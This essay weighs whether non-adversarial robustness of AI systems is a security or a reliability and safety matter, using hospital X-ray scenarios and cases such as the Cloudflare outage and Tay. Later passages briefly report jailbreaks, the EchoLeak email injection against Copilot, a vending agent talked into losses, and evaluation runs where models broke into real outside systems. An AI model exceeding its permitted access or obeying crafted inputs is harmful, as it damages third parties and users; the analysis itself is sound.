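# Whether robustness without an attacker is a matter for security or for reliability and safety teams

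## Robustness without an attacker, and the teams that could own it

Robustness is a system's ability to keep a stated level of performance under a stated range of changed conditions. In artificial intelligence, it covers two bodies of work. Adversarial robustness concerns inputs or conditions that someone has chosen in order to make the system fail, and it fits well within computer security. Non-adversarial robustness, which many researchers call natural robustness, concerns stresses that nobody chose for that purpose, such as a new camera, a noisy sensor, a crowded server, or an odd but innocent request. Engineers disagree about where the non-adversarial kind belongs, and reliability, safety and security teams each have some claim to it.

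### Which performance, and which changes

The word "robust" alone conveys very little about a system. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the robustness requirement in the European Union's AI Act, breaks the term into two questions: robustness of what, and robustness to what.

"Of what" means the aspect of performance that has to stay stable, and the choice depends on which mistakes would be worst. A video filter for children needs high precision, so that nearly everything it lets through is harmless, even if it also blocks plenty of acceptable videos. A shop may prefer high recall and accept false alerts as long as its system flags most shoplifters. Engineers measure the chosen figure under ordinary conditions, then decide how far below that baseline it may fall, allowing a smaller drop when the stakes are higher.

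A hospital might use a model to score chest X-rays by urgency and move the dangerous-looking ones, such as those showing a collapsed lung, to the top of the radiologist's list. A common measure of such a model is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random urgent image gets a higher score than a random non-urgent one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5. Suppose the model reaches 0.95 on the hospital's ordinary images and the hospital requires at least 0.92. That requirement settles only part of "of what", because the AUROC doesn't measure speed. A perfect ranking that arrives four hours late doesn't help a patient with a collapsed lung, so the hospital also needs a time limit, such as a score within five minutes of the exposure.

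"To what" refers to the changes the system has to withstand. A promise of robustness to "different inputs" is too vague to test, because a model may cope with many kinds of data from one field and fail completely on data from another. The changes worth testing also depend on the use. Tamponi and colleagues repeat an example from earlier work in which protection against deliberate attack is crucial for a self-driving car but may not matter to an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus.

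### Stresses with and without an attacker

The non-adversarial stress that machine-learning researchers discuss most is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Tamponi and colleagues compare two medical studies. In one, researchers trained a neural network to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen. They then compared its AUROC on further images from Shenzhen with its AUROC on an American collection, which also contained other lung abnormalities. The American images differed because they came from different patients, not because anyone was trying to fool the network.

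The other study tested a network that detects kidney cancer in images of tissue. The researchers ran six attack methods, each at three strengths. These methods make precise, subtle changes to an image to maximise the chance of a wrong answer. The researchers reported the AUROC and the share of attacks that succeeded, which has no equivalent in the tuberculosis study. The two networks are of the same general type and do similar work, but the tests have little in common.

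Sensor noise, such as grain, blur, dead pixels or rain on a lens, arises closer to the equipment. It also changes the data, and Tamponi and colleagues treat natural robustness and distribution shift as roughly the same thing. That works well enough for images but badly for overload and faulty tools, where each individual input to the model may look ordinary.

*The Intersection of Security and Reliability*, the first chapter of an O'Reilly book by Google engineers, describes an overload at Google on September 27, 2012. The transport team emailed thousands of employees that the WiFi password on the commuter buses had changed. Employees looked up the new one in an internal password manager, which its developers had built years earlier for a small group of system administrators. Their requests were all legitimate, but the main copy of the service stopped responding. The load balancer, which spreads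 requests over several machines, sent the traffic to the second copy, and that failed in the same way. Restarting the service required a smart card from a safe. An engineer in Australia could not open the safe there because the combination was in the password manager, and the engineers eventually drilled into the safe.

Tool failure matters most for AI agents, which are language models that plan and then act through tools such as web browsers, databases and code interpreters. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that a small error early in a chain of steps can cascade into an action with serious effects. For example, if a calendar service gives an appointment-booking agent yesterday's copy of the calendar, every later step relies on outdated information, although no single message looks wrong. An attacker can use the same route. Qi and colleagues cite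 EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking anything.

A definition of robustness that covers only changes in a model's input leaves out problems such as crowded servers and broken tools. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes them by defining robustness more broadly, as a system's ability to maintain its performance "under a variety of circumstances".

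### One patient, four stresses

A patient with a collapsed lung arrives at the hospital that uses the ranking model, and the patient's X-ray should go to the top of the list. Here are four ways it might not get there in time.

A model that scores chest X-rays can fail to flag a collapsed lung promptly for several reasons. The hospital may have bought a new scanner whose images differ slightly in contrast from those the model learned from, so the model gives the collapsed lung a middling score. An old scanner's detector, the plate that turns X-rays into a digital image, may have begun to fail, leaving a band of noise across the lung. A motorway pile-up may have filled the emergency department, so that an image the model would score correctly is waiting behind two hundred others. Or someone with access to the image store may have deliberately altered the image, too slightly for a radiologist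 to notice but enough to lower the score.

Only the altered image involves an attacker. In all four cases the same patient waits for the same treatment, and someone at the bedside may be unable to tell the cases apart. The hospital is invented, but its first stress is familiar. Tamponi and colleagues list the scanner model, along with patient size and radiation dose, among the variations that a system for computed tomography may have to withstand.

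### Reliability, safety, resilience and security

Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. It differs from robustness because it is tied to those conditions, so a ranking model can be reliable on the old scanner and fail on the new one.

Safety means not endangering people, property or the environment. A reliable system can still be unsafe. If the specification for the ranking model overlooked small children, the model could meet it consistently and still put sick children at the bottom of the list.

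Resilience is the ability to withstand an unexpected adverse event and return to normal function. Suppose the model crashes during the pile-up, the radiologists read the images in order of arrival, and the model is back in ten minutes. Then the hospital's arrangements are resilient, even though the model is not robust to the surge.

Security means protecting a system and its data, and people disagree over whether that includes protecting them from accidents. Information security traditionally covers three properties. Confidentiality means that only the people entitled to see data, such as a patient's X-ray, can see it. Integrity means that the data is correct, so the image on the radiologist's screen is the one the detector took and belongs to the right patient. Availability means that the image and its score are there when the radiologist needs them.

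Accidents can damage confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the O'Reilly chapter gives an example of each. Pilots have broadcast private cockpit conversations because a microphone button stuck, which is a loss of confidentiality without an attacker. In 2015, Google's reliability engineers found a loss of integrity in a few blocks of stored data, which no longer matched their cryptographic checks. These checks are short codes computed from the data that change if even one bit does. The engineers suspected faulty memory, so they wrote a program that flipped each bit in turn and recomputed the code until it matched, and they recovered all the data. Availability suffered in 2017 when a power failure at Delta Airlines shut down key computers, leading the airline to cancel almost 700 flights.

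Safety and security can also require conflicting designs. An electronic door lock that opens when the power fails lets people out of a burning building, but it also lets in a burglar who has cut the power.

### What the engineers do all week

The most detailed public account of a reliability engineer's week comes from Google, which calls the job site reliability engineering. Google's *Practices* recommends spending about a third of the time on operations, which means being on call, answering requests, handling incidents, and writing postmortems (reviews that follow an incident). It recommends spending the rest on projects that make the service more reliable, such as automated releases or better storage. According to Google's *Introduction* to the field, an engineer on call should face at most two events in a shift of eight to twelve hours, because more would leave no time to learn from them.

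These engineers measure availability, which they calculate from the mean time to failure and the mean time to repair. A service that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and takes an hour to repair is up 1,000 hours out of every 1,001, or about 99.9% of the time. They also work with an error budget, which is one minus the availability target. A target of 99.99% leaves a budget of 0.01%, a little over four minutes in a thirty-day month. The engineers aim to stay within the budget, not to eliminate outages, and they use what is left of it to release faster, even though releases are risky. Google traces roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. Google makes an exception for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes, where 100% is a sensible target.

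Safety engineers start from harm to people. In England's National Health Service (NHS), the person closest to the X-ray model would be a clinical safety officer. The duties in NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* include hazard workshops, a hazard log, and a safety case report, which sets out the argument and evidence that a system is safe enough to use. In a workshop, the officer might ask radiologists what happens to a patient whose image gets too low a score, and who would notice. The officer grades each hazard by how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. A good result is that no patients are injured and every hazard in the log has either a control that has been shown to work or a reasoned decision to accept the risk.

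Most NHS organisations have few people for this. EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS* summarises a survey that 211 of 239 NHS trusts and care boards answered. On average, they had the equivalent of 1.1 full-time safety officers, and even that figure overstates their capacity, because officers commonly had clinical duties as well. The organisations lacked documented assurance against the safety standards for 70.1% of the digital systems in use.

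Reliability work has started to include safety engineering, at least at Google. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) devotes a chapter to safety engineering for software, because a major outage can happen when no component has failed. Engineers then have nothing broken to repair and have to study how the working parts interact.

Security engineers work against an opponent. Heather Adkins, who leads Google's Office of Cybersecurity Resilience, describes how this sets their work apart from reliability engineering in Google's *The One With Heather Adkins*, a podcast interview recorded in November 2025. When reliability engineers find the cause of an incident, they usually fix it as fast as they can. Security engineers who find an intruder have to decide when to cut the intruder off, because the intruder can react. They first try to identify every machine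 and piece of data the intruder may have touched. They also keep the incident out of the company's general outage tracker, in case the intruder is reading it. Much of their remaining work is upkeep, such as upgrading software, maintaining strong logins, and configuring systems so that nothing is open to the internet. Google also employs red teams, who break into its systems and report how they did it. Despite these differences, Google's security and reliability teams use the same framework for managing incidents.

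Security is harder to quantify than reliability. Reliability engineers can often assume that components fail independently. If each of two copies of a service is down 1% of the time, both are down together only 0.01% of the time. An attacker who has learned how to bring down one copy will do the same to the other, so multiplying the two probabilities no longer works. (The same flood of requests also brought down both copies of Google's password manager, with no attacker involved.) Security engineers therefore rely on analysis of the design and on simulated attacks. They look at whether the attack got through, whether anyone detected it and how much damage it could have done.

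Security teams can't easily tell whether they have succeeded. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Secure Systems* says the primary objective of most secure systems is to keep adversaries from doing bad things. But as Wildpaner recalls from his years of testing networks, in *Foreword by Michael Wildpaner*, defenders have to guard against every possible attack because an attacker needs only one weakness. A month with no detected intrusions may mean that the defences are good, or that nobody has noticed the intruder.

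### What kind of problem, and whose

When the new scanner pushes the patient's image down the list, the hospital can ask whether this is a security problem even though no attacker caused it. That is a conceptual question about what "security" should cover. The hospital can also ask who should have prevented the problem and who should fix it now, which is an organisational question whose answer depends on skills, budgets, working hours and access to the machines.

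Companies find it hard to decide how to organise the work even for problems that everyone calls security. Hansen (2020), writing as Google's vice president of security engineering in *Introducing our new book “Building Secure and Reliable Systems”*, said he had seen people in organisations of every size struggle over whether security should be centralised or federated, independent or embedded. Google observes in the book that many organisations divide the work among separate teams for development, testing, security, reliability and operations.

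How a hospital classifies a problem does not determine which team should handle it. A hospital might regard the patient surge as purely a reliability problem and still give it to the security team because only that team has staff on duty at night. Another might classify all four stresses as security problems but leave the new scanner to its medical physicists, who know how the images should look.

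## Four tests for what counts as a security problem

Engineers who agree on every fact about the hospital's new scanner can still disagree over whether it caused a security problem, because they apply different tests. Four are common. Under the intent test, a failure is a security problem if someone meant to cause it. Under the direction test, the answer depends on whether the system needs protection from its surroundings or the surroundings need protection from the system. Under the property test, any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability is a security problem. Under the all-causes test, anything else that leads to a loss is also a security problem.

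The four X-ray stresses distinguish these tests fairly well, and two more hypothetical cases help. In the first, a records clerk clearing out duplicates accidentally deletes the earlier X-rays of forty patients. In the second, the ranking model learned mostly from images of men, so it gives a woman with a collapsed lung a lower score than a man with the same injury. Nobody has tampered with the model, and it works as its developers built it.

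### The intent test

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) state the intent test precisely in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. By their definitions, an AI system is safe if it avoids "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use. It is secure if it remains "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", so that it keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability.

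A security problem therefore involves an asset, an adversary who means harm, and a vulnerability, which is a weakness the adversary could use. The problem can exist before an adversary appears. If anyone on the hospital's network could overwrite the ranking model, the model is insecure even when nobody tries.

Lin and colleagues illustrate the difference between safety and security with an example in which Alice sends Bob a message, m, over a noisy line. Alice can attach a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short code she computes from the message by a public rule. Bob applies the same rule to the message he receives, and if the result doesn't match the checksum, he knows that noise has corrupted the message. The checksum doesn't protect against an eavesdropper, Eve, who can change the message and compute a new checksum to match. Against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k),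 which also depends on a secret key, k, that only she and Bob have. The noise is a safety concern and Eve is a security concern, although either can leave Bob with the wrong message.

Lin and colleagues list robustness to natural distribution shift among the topics of safety research, which makes the shift caused by the hospital's new scanner a safety matter. They also classify a model that misreads an X-ray because of image artifacts, such as those the failing detector produces, as a safety problem. They add that a medical AI system can be secure against data breaches and still be unsafe because of bias.

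The causes that the intent test puts outside security have little in common except that nobody meant any harm. Schön (2010), in *Sécurité des systèmes critiques et cybercriminalité*, makes the same distinction for critical computer systems such as railway signalling. He separates cybercrime, a human action with intent to harm, from internal hardware failures, disturbances from the environment, and people's unintentional mistakes in designing or operating the system.

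Accidental leaks are hard to classify with the intent test. If a secretary emails a patient's X-ray to the wrong address, most people would call that a breach of information security, even though there is no adversary. *The Opportunity to Regulate Cybersecurity in the EU (and the World)* (2022) defines security as freedom from adversarial failures and safety as freedom from accident or losses. It also treats the retrieval of personal information, by adversarial or non-adversarial means, as having no direct safety element. The misdirected X-ray therefore doesn't clearly fit either definition.

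### The direction test

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security by what is harmed. Safety typically means preventing harm that a system might do to its external environment, while security typically means protecting the system itself from harm and exploitation by malicious outsiders. Preventing a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian is therefore a safety problem, and stopping someone from slipping false examples into the car's training data is a security problem.

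They apply the distinction to a dispute over jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a chatbot past the guardrails meant to stop it giving harmful answers. Critics at the time argued that a jailbroken chatbot's instructions for building a bomb were naive and impractical, so jailbreaks posed little danger. Someone using the direction test can accept this and still call the jailbreak a security failure, because the guardrail is part of the system and an outsider has broken it.

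An attack on the system can also harm people. If someone alters the X-ray so that the model scores it too low, the patient waits too long for treatment. Qi, Huang and colleagues, citing Burns, McDermid and Dobson (1992) on the interplay between safety and security, class the start of such a chain as a security problem and the resulting harm to people as a safety problem.

Their wording still includes malicious outsiders, so its results match the intent test's in all six hospital cases. A simpler version of the direction test leaves malice out. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) reports that Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety as concerning harm the system does to its environment, and security as concerning harm the environment does to the system. On that version, the new scanner, the failing detector and the patient surge are all security problems, because each affects the model from outside.

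*Not All Anquan Is the Same* presents this as a concise view that captures the difference in direction, not as a complete definition. If it were a complete definition, it would strangely count rain on a camera lens and lightning that destroys a server as security problems.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system is only the ranking model, a worn detector in the scanner is an outside disturbance, but if it is everything in the X-ray department, the detector is a broken internal part. An engineer can therefore move the problem from security to safety by counting the scanner as part of the system, without changing anything in the hospital.

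Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, reviewed existing definitions of safety and security and built a scheme for comparing them. The scheme has two separate axes, direction (system or environment) and intent (malicious or accidental), and SEMA is an acronym of those four terms. They applied the scheme to definitions from the power grid, nuclear power generation, and telecommunications and data networks, and found inconsistencies and overlaps between them.

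Much of the argument about non-adversarial robustness is about accidents that come from outside the system, which the two axes classify differently. Someone who alters an X-ray acts maliciously and from outside, so the case is security by both intent and direction. The biased model accidentally harms the people around it, so the case is safety by both. The new scanner affects the system accidentally but from outside, so the case is safety by intent and security by direction. The same is true of the failing detector and the surge.

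The axes also lead to different classifications when harm is malicious but runs outward, from the model to other people. A fraudster might use a voice-cloning model, working exactly as its developers intended, to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. The fraudster means harm but does not harm the model. Lin and colleagues are not quite consistent about such cases. Their definition of security covers attacks on the AI system, but they also list deliberate misuse of chatbots to produce disinformation as a security concern.

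### The property test

The property test is attractive because people can apply it without first identifying a culprit. If the scores arrive too late, the hospital has lost availability, and it can confirm this by checking when they arrived. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the fullest treatment of the properties and defines security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

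The paper by Avižienis and colleagues brings together two research communities. Dependability researchers, who study how far people can justifiably trust a system's service, had realized that non-malicious faults were only part of their problem. Security researchers had concentrated on confidentiality and had realized that they needed to give more attention to integrity and availability. The paper therefore puts malicious and non-malicious causes into one classification.

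They call the cause of a problem a fault, the bad state it produces inside the system an error, and the incorrect service users receive a failure. In the hospital, the worn detector is a fault, the band of noise in the stored image is an error, and the low score is a failure. If the radiologist ignores the model and reads that image first, the error does not harm the patient.

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, including whether a fault is natural or human-made, affects hardware or software, starts inside or outside the system, and is malicious or not. Eight two-way choices give 256 combinations, but many make no sense. A fault caused by a cosmic ray, for example, can't be malicious. They identify 31 likely combinations, of which only six are malicious. The other 25 include worn-out hardware, noisy input lines, operators' mistakes, and wrong settings introduced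 while changing a running system. Only the six malicious combinations can be security problems under the intent test, but any of the 31 can be under the property test if it makes the system lose one of the three properties.

Avižienis and colleagues also separate a person's objective from the person's intent. A radiographer who skips an image check to clear a queue acts deliberately, but not maliciously. They distinguish such bad decisions from slips, which people make without noticing, and from attacks. The intent test therefore has to specify intent to do harm, because many accidents begin with a deliberate act.

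In this scheme, a vulnerability is an internal fault that allows an external fault to harm the system, whether or not anyone intends harm. Avižienis and colleagues liken an intruder who exploits a flaw to a physical disturbance that gets in through missing shielding. A hospital could likewise call the model's sensitivity to small changes in contrast a vulnerability before it knew whether a new scanner or an attacker would expose it.

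Their definition of security is narrower than the property test, though. Integrity in general means that nobody and nothing has improperly altered the system. For security, they take "improper" to mean "unauthorized", and they require availability for authorised actions only. The clerk's deletion is hard to classify under that rule, because the clerk had permission to delete files in general, but nobody had authorised deleting those forty patients' X-rays. If a software bug had wiped the same files, nobody would have authorised the deletion in any sense. The requirement excludes some accidents, but not all.

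Integrity can also be defined narrowly or widely. The narrow definition requires only that the data and the model are unaltered. By that definition the new scanner causes no loss of integrity, because its images are genuine and the model is the one the hospital installed. Qi, Huang and colleagues describe system integrity as performing the intended function in an unimpaired manner, free from unauthorised manipulation. The new scanner damages integrity on the first half of that description, because the model underrates collapsed lungs, but not on the second, because nobody has manipulated anything. Using only the first half would make every malfunction a security problem.

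Even if integrity is defined narrowly, the property test covers much that people don't usually call security. A power cut or a full disk makes the ranking model unavailable, but few people would say the hospital had suffered a security failure unless someone had cut the power on purpose.

### The all-causes test

Under the all-causes test, a loss counts as a security problem whatever its source. Vallée, in *Information security and safety for risk management*, says that security covers both random events, which are dangers, and deliberate events, which are threats. A hospital might find this test convenient, since a patient whose X-ray is misplaced needs treatment just as urgently whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

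Vallée's article is a translation from French, which weakens it as evidence of how English-speaking engineers use the word "security". French uses *sécurité* for both safety and security, and Schön complains that this often confuses even well-informed readers. Qi, Huang and colleagues point out that Chinese and Russian also have a single word for both, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* proposes separate Chinese terms, *anquanxing* for safety and *anbaoxing* for security. Someone who seems to apply the all-causes test in English may only be translating a word that covers both meanings.

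The technical term "dependability" already covers nearly everything the all-causes test would. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) describes how Laprie introduced the term as part of an effort to standardise the language of fault-tolerant computing. Words such as "reliability" had acquired specialised meanings, and researchers wanted one term that covered fault tolerance, reliability, correctness, safety, survivability and security. If "security" took on this broader meaning, engineers would need a new word for protection against attackers.

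The all-causes test also departs furthest from how people ordinarily use the word "security". The biased model is a serious problem that may delay treatment for hundreds of women, but most of them would be surprised to hear it called a security problem. It would be just as surprising to hear the term used for a specification that overlooked small children.

### Six cases under the four tests

The table applies each test to the four X-ray stresses, the deleted records and the biased model. The system means the ranking model and the computers and files it depends on, while the scanner, staff and patients are its surroundings. The direction column uses the version without malice. The property column uses narrow integrity and ignores authorisation.

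| Case | Intent test | Direction test | Property test | All-causes test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New scanner | No: nobody meant harm | Yes: the change comes from outside | No: the image is genuine, and the model is intact and running | Yes: the patient waits too long |
| Failing detector | No: a part wore out | Yes: the noise comes from outside | Arguable: the image is wrong, but nothing altered it after capture | Yes: the patient waits too long |
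| Patient surge | No: every request is legitimate | Yes: outside demand overwhelms the system | Yes: the score is not available in time | Yes: the patient waits too long |
| Altered image | Yes: someone meant to lower the score | Yes: a person interfered with the system's data | Yes: the image has lost its integrity | Yes: the patient waits too long |
| Accidental deletion of records | No: the clerk made a mistake | Yes: a person damaged the system's data | Yes: the records are no longer available | Yes: doctors lose the earlier images |
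| Biased but undisturbed model | No: nobody meant harm | No: the harm runs from the system to patients | No: the data and model are secret, unaltered and available | Yes: women wait longer than they should |

If all six happened in one year, the hospital could report one security problem under one test, three or four under another, five under a third, and six under the fourth. Only the altered image counts as a security problem under all four tests. The biased model counts only under the all-causes test.

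The tests don't give the same result for all three innocent X-ray stresses. Overload is a security problem under every test except the intent test, because availability is one of the three protected properties. Distribution shift has a weaker claim to being a security problem, since the new scanner leaves the data and the model as they should be. A hospital could reasonably call overload a security problem and leave distribution shift to the people who maintain the model, so "non-adversarial robustness" may be too broad a category to classify as a whole.

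Ordinary judgement doesn't clearly favour any one test. It agrees with the intent test on the new scanner and the worn detector, which sound like equipment trouble. It seems closer to the property test on lost or leaked records, where people tend to ask whether the information was protected before they ask whether anyone wanted it. The bare direction test matches ordinary judgement least on the weather, and the all-causes test matches it least on bias. The intent test can't give an answer when the hospital can't tell whether an image was altered on purpose.

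### Whether one field contains the other

Researchers also disagree about whether safety includes security, or security includes safety. Rushby already described the relationship as "much debated" in the early 1990s. How people arrange the two fields can determine where they place non-adversarial robustness before they examine a particular system, such as a scanner.

*When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, a post on the AI policy website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), suggests that security may be viewed as a subgroup of safety, with malicious actors as an added difficulty. The post gives its writers' views, not the OECD's. In one of its accidental incidents, a traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and British officials fined an unrelated person. In one of its security incidents, fraudulent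 prompts allegedly led a trading agent to transfer 55.5 ether, a cryptocurrency. On this view, every security incident is a harmful event, but many harmful events have no attacker, and the new scanner case is one of these.

They also describe a defect that can cause either accidental harm or a security incident. A face-recognition system might systematically fail to recognise people with certain features as human, which could harm those people without any attacker. Someone else might alter their features to become invisible to a home security camera that uses the same system. To address the deception, engineers need to know how easily people can make the change, how widely the trick is known, and which other products share the components. A report on the accidental harm wouldn't normally include those details, which is one reason the writers want extra fields for security incidents.

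Others treat safety as part of security. Qi, Huang and colleagues cite Thacker (2023) as an example from the security community. On this view, non-adversarial robustness belongs to security because all of safety does. This is a weak reason for the classification because it isn't specific to robustness and would apply equally to the biased model.

By contrast, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) places adversarial robustness under safety, as Lin and colleagues note, so an attack on an X-ray model and a change of scanner would both be safety problems. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use of "AI safety" to early worries about powerful future systems. People with those worries mainly wanted to protect humanity from the systems, and guarding the systems against attackers was a smaller part of that task. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 also includes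 malicious use under safety.

When a broad label covers several topics, some of them can be overlooked. Qi, Huang and colleagues searched Touvron and colleagues' 2023 technical report on a language model and found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security", none of which were about AI security issues. A word count is crude evidence, because a report can discuss attacks without using the word "security", but it suggests that treating security as part of safety doesn't ensure that anyone writes about it.

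Khlaaf (2023), also cited by Qi, Huang and colleagues, treats alignment, system safety and security as distinct concepts. Alignment means making a system pursue what people actually want. In that division, the new scanner would fit best under system safety, because the hospital gave the model the right goal and nobody is attacking it.

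## When it is unclear whether there is an attacker

To apply the intent test, an engineer has to find out what caused a failure and then decide whether anyone behind it counts as an attacker. People sometimes have to start repairs before they know the cause. In other cases, the culprits are known but were only curious or bored. In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several organisations although no person wanted them to.

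### An outage that looked like an attack

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors and blocks attacks on the way. On November 18, 2025, much of that network stopped delivering pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account the same day. Nobody had attacked the company, but its staff first suspected a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, in which many machines send a service more traffic than it can handle.

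Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot, and its customers can block requests with suspicious scores. The model depends on a file listing the traits, or features, that it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every five minutes to react to new kinds of bot. At 11:05 UTC, during routine maintenance, engineers changed the permissions on a database to make it more secure and reliable. The query that builds the file then began to return duplicate features. The model normally uses about 60 features, and the software had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

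Some customers were still on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Those with rules to block bots turned away many genuine visitors.

The staff had sensible reasons to suspect an attack. The engineers were updating the database gradually, so each rebuild could produce a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran the query. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page also went down, although it runs on another company's equipment and doesn't depend on Cloudflare. This was a coincidence, but some staff thought that someone was attacking both. After a recent run of very large DDoS attacks, people in the internal chat room also worried that this was the next one.

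Cloudflare's staff wrongly suspected an attack for at most two hours and five minutes. They began investigating at 11:32, and by 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was to blame. Cloudflare doesn't record when the suspicion began or ended. Staff also spent part of that time wrongly investigating a storage service that seemed to be slowing down everything else. They stopped distributing the bad file at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Suspecting an attack may have prolonged the outage, but Cloudflare's timeline doesn't show by how much.

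### What a team needs before it knows the cause

When the investigation began at 11:32, nobody could have applied the intent test correctly. The property test was easy to apply, because an automated check had detected the loss of service a minute earlier. The team knew that customers' websites were failing and had to act on that.

Cloudflare benefited most from having a way to restore some service without a diagnosis. At 13:05, half an hour before they were sure of the cause, staff moved two affected services onto an earlier version of the routing software. That version had the same fault, but the fault affected it less, so the damage shrank. The people who knew what had changed that morning had the answer, but a team in this position also needs people who know what an attack looks like, and both groups should be on the same call.

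Measurements from outside a service can narrow the possible causes of an outage. ThousandEyes (2025), a company that monitors internet services, observed that network connections to Cloudflare's servers were working but that the servers were returning errors while processing requests. This suggested an internal fault but didn't prove one, because a flood of requests can also overload servers until they return errors.

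Acting before the cause is known is risky because the right response to an accident can be the wrong response to an attack. Security engineers sometimes delay a fix on purpose, as Adkins explained. If a bad file is an accident, the team should replace it at once. If an intruder planted it, replacing it may warn the intruder and destroy evidence. A careful team can reduce this conflict by saving a copy of the file and the logs first, which takes little time and helps with either explanation. (A DDoS attack is an easier case, since the attackers are outside and already know that they have been noticed.)

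The opposite mistake, treating an attack as a fault, may be worse. Suppose the hospital's ranking model starts giving low scores to collapsed lungs a week after the new scanner arrives. The staff will probably blame the scanner and book an engineer to adjust it. If someone has been altering images, that person gets another week of access to the image store.

All this is a good argument for a shared first response to accidents and attacks, but a weaker one for calling accidents security problems. The cause of Cloudflare's outage was the same at 11:32, when nobody knew it yet, as it was at 13:37, and once engineers knew the cause, they could clearly classify the outage by the intent test. Similarly, doctors in an emergency department treat a broken hip before they know whether the patient fell or was pushed, but that doesn't make a fall a kind of assault. One outage is also poor evidence of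 how often engineers mistake accidents for attacks.

Still, the accident affected security. Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of information about senders' reputations, so it detected spam less accurately. Its login service for other companies' applications failed safely, because people who couldn't log in saw an error page and never reached the application. After the main fault was fixed, a backlog of legitimate customers trying to log in to Cloudflare's own dashboard began to overwhelm it, a smaller version of what staff had feared from attackers. The dashboard recovered at about 15:30.

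Cloudflare also borrowed a security practice for its repairs. It said it would check the configuration files it generates itself as strictly as it checks input from users. Programmers normally check users' input strictly because some users are hostile, but here the same checks would have caught a colleague's honest mistake.

### People who make systems fail for fun

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated a good-natured young American woman. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged remarks, and then making its own. A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Peter Lee, a vice president of Microsoft Research, apologised the next day.

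Qi, Huang and colleagues normally divide situations into adversarial and non-adversarial ones, but they admit there is a grey area between them. Casual users sometimes give a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, and the paper mentions Tay as an example of the harm this can do.

Microsoft's description makes the users sound like attackers, while Qi, Huang and colleagues make them sound like people passing the time. Both may be right, because a coordinated group could have started the abuse and others could have joined in to see what would happen. Microsoft also had a reason to emphasise the abuse, since doing so shifted some of the blame for a badly prepared chatbot onto the public.

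Whether the curious users were attackers depends on what an attacker must intend. Lin and colleagues require an attacker to mean harm, while a broader definition includes anyone who deliberately tries to make a system fail. Someone who sent Tay an insult to see whether the chatbot would repeat it is an attacker on the broader definition, but perhaps not on the narrower one. The broader definition is more useful to the engineer who has to fix the chatbot, because a person who keeps trying phrases until one works will find the same weakness whether malicious or bored. The motive matters more to whoever decides whether to ban the user or call the police.

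Even under the broader definition, it is hard to say whether people who only want a bargain are attackers. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Anthropic intended this as a routine evaluation, not a stress test. Claude found suitable drinks and adjusted its stock to what employees liked, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. By the end of the month it had lost money. Anthropic later improved the system, which then did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

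An employee who asks the vending machine for a discount is acting like an ordinary customer, but a colleague who has heard that the machine accepts any sad story, and invents one, is doing something closer to an attack. The two requests could be identical in the log. Gardhouse and colleagues treat the unreliable performance of agents and the malicious misuse of agents as separate problems for regulators, and the vending machine is an example of how one can turn into the other as customers learn what works.

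One workable rule is to call an input adversarial if someone chose it because it would make the system misbehave, even if they meant no harm. By that rule, the insults people used to test Tay were adversarial, and the ordinary haggler's inputs were not. The rule doesn't help an engineer who has only the log, but it removes the need to judge whether a prank was malicious.

### Agents that broke in without being told to

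In the Tay and vending machine cases, an investigator could at least ask about a person's motives. This is harder when an AI agent takes the harmful step itself.

Before Anthropic releases a model, it tests how well the model can break into computers. In a typical exercise, the model receives a fictional scenario and has to retrieve secret text from another machine. In July 2026, the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained access to real systems belonging to three outside organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that provided the test environment. For most of each run, the models treated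 the real computers they found as part of the exercise.

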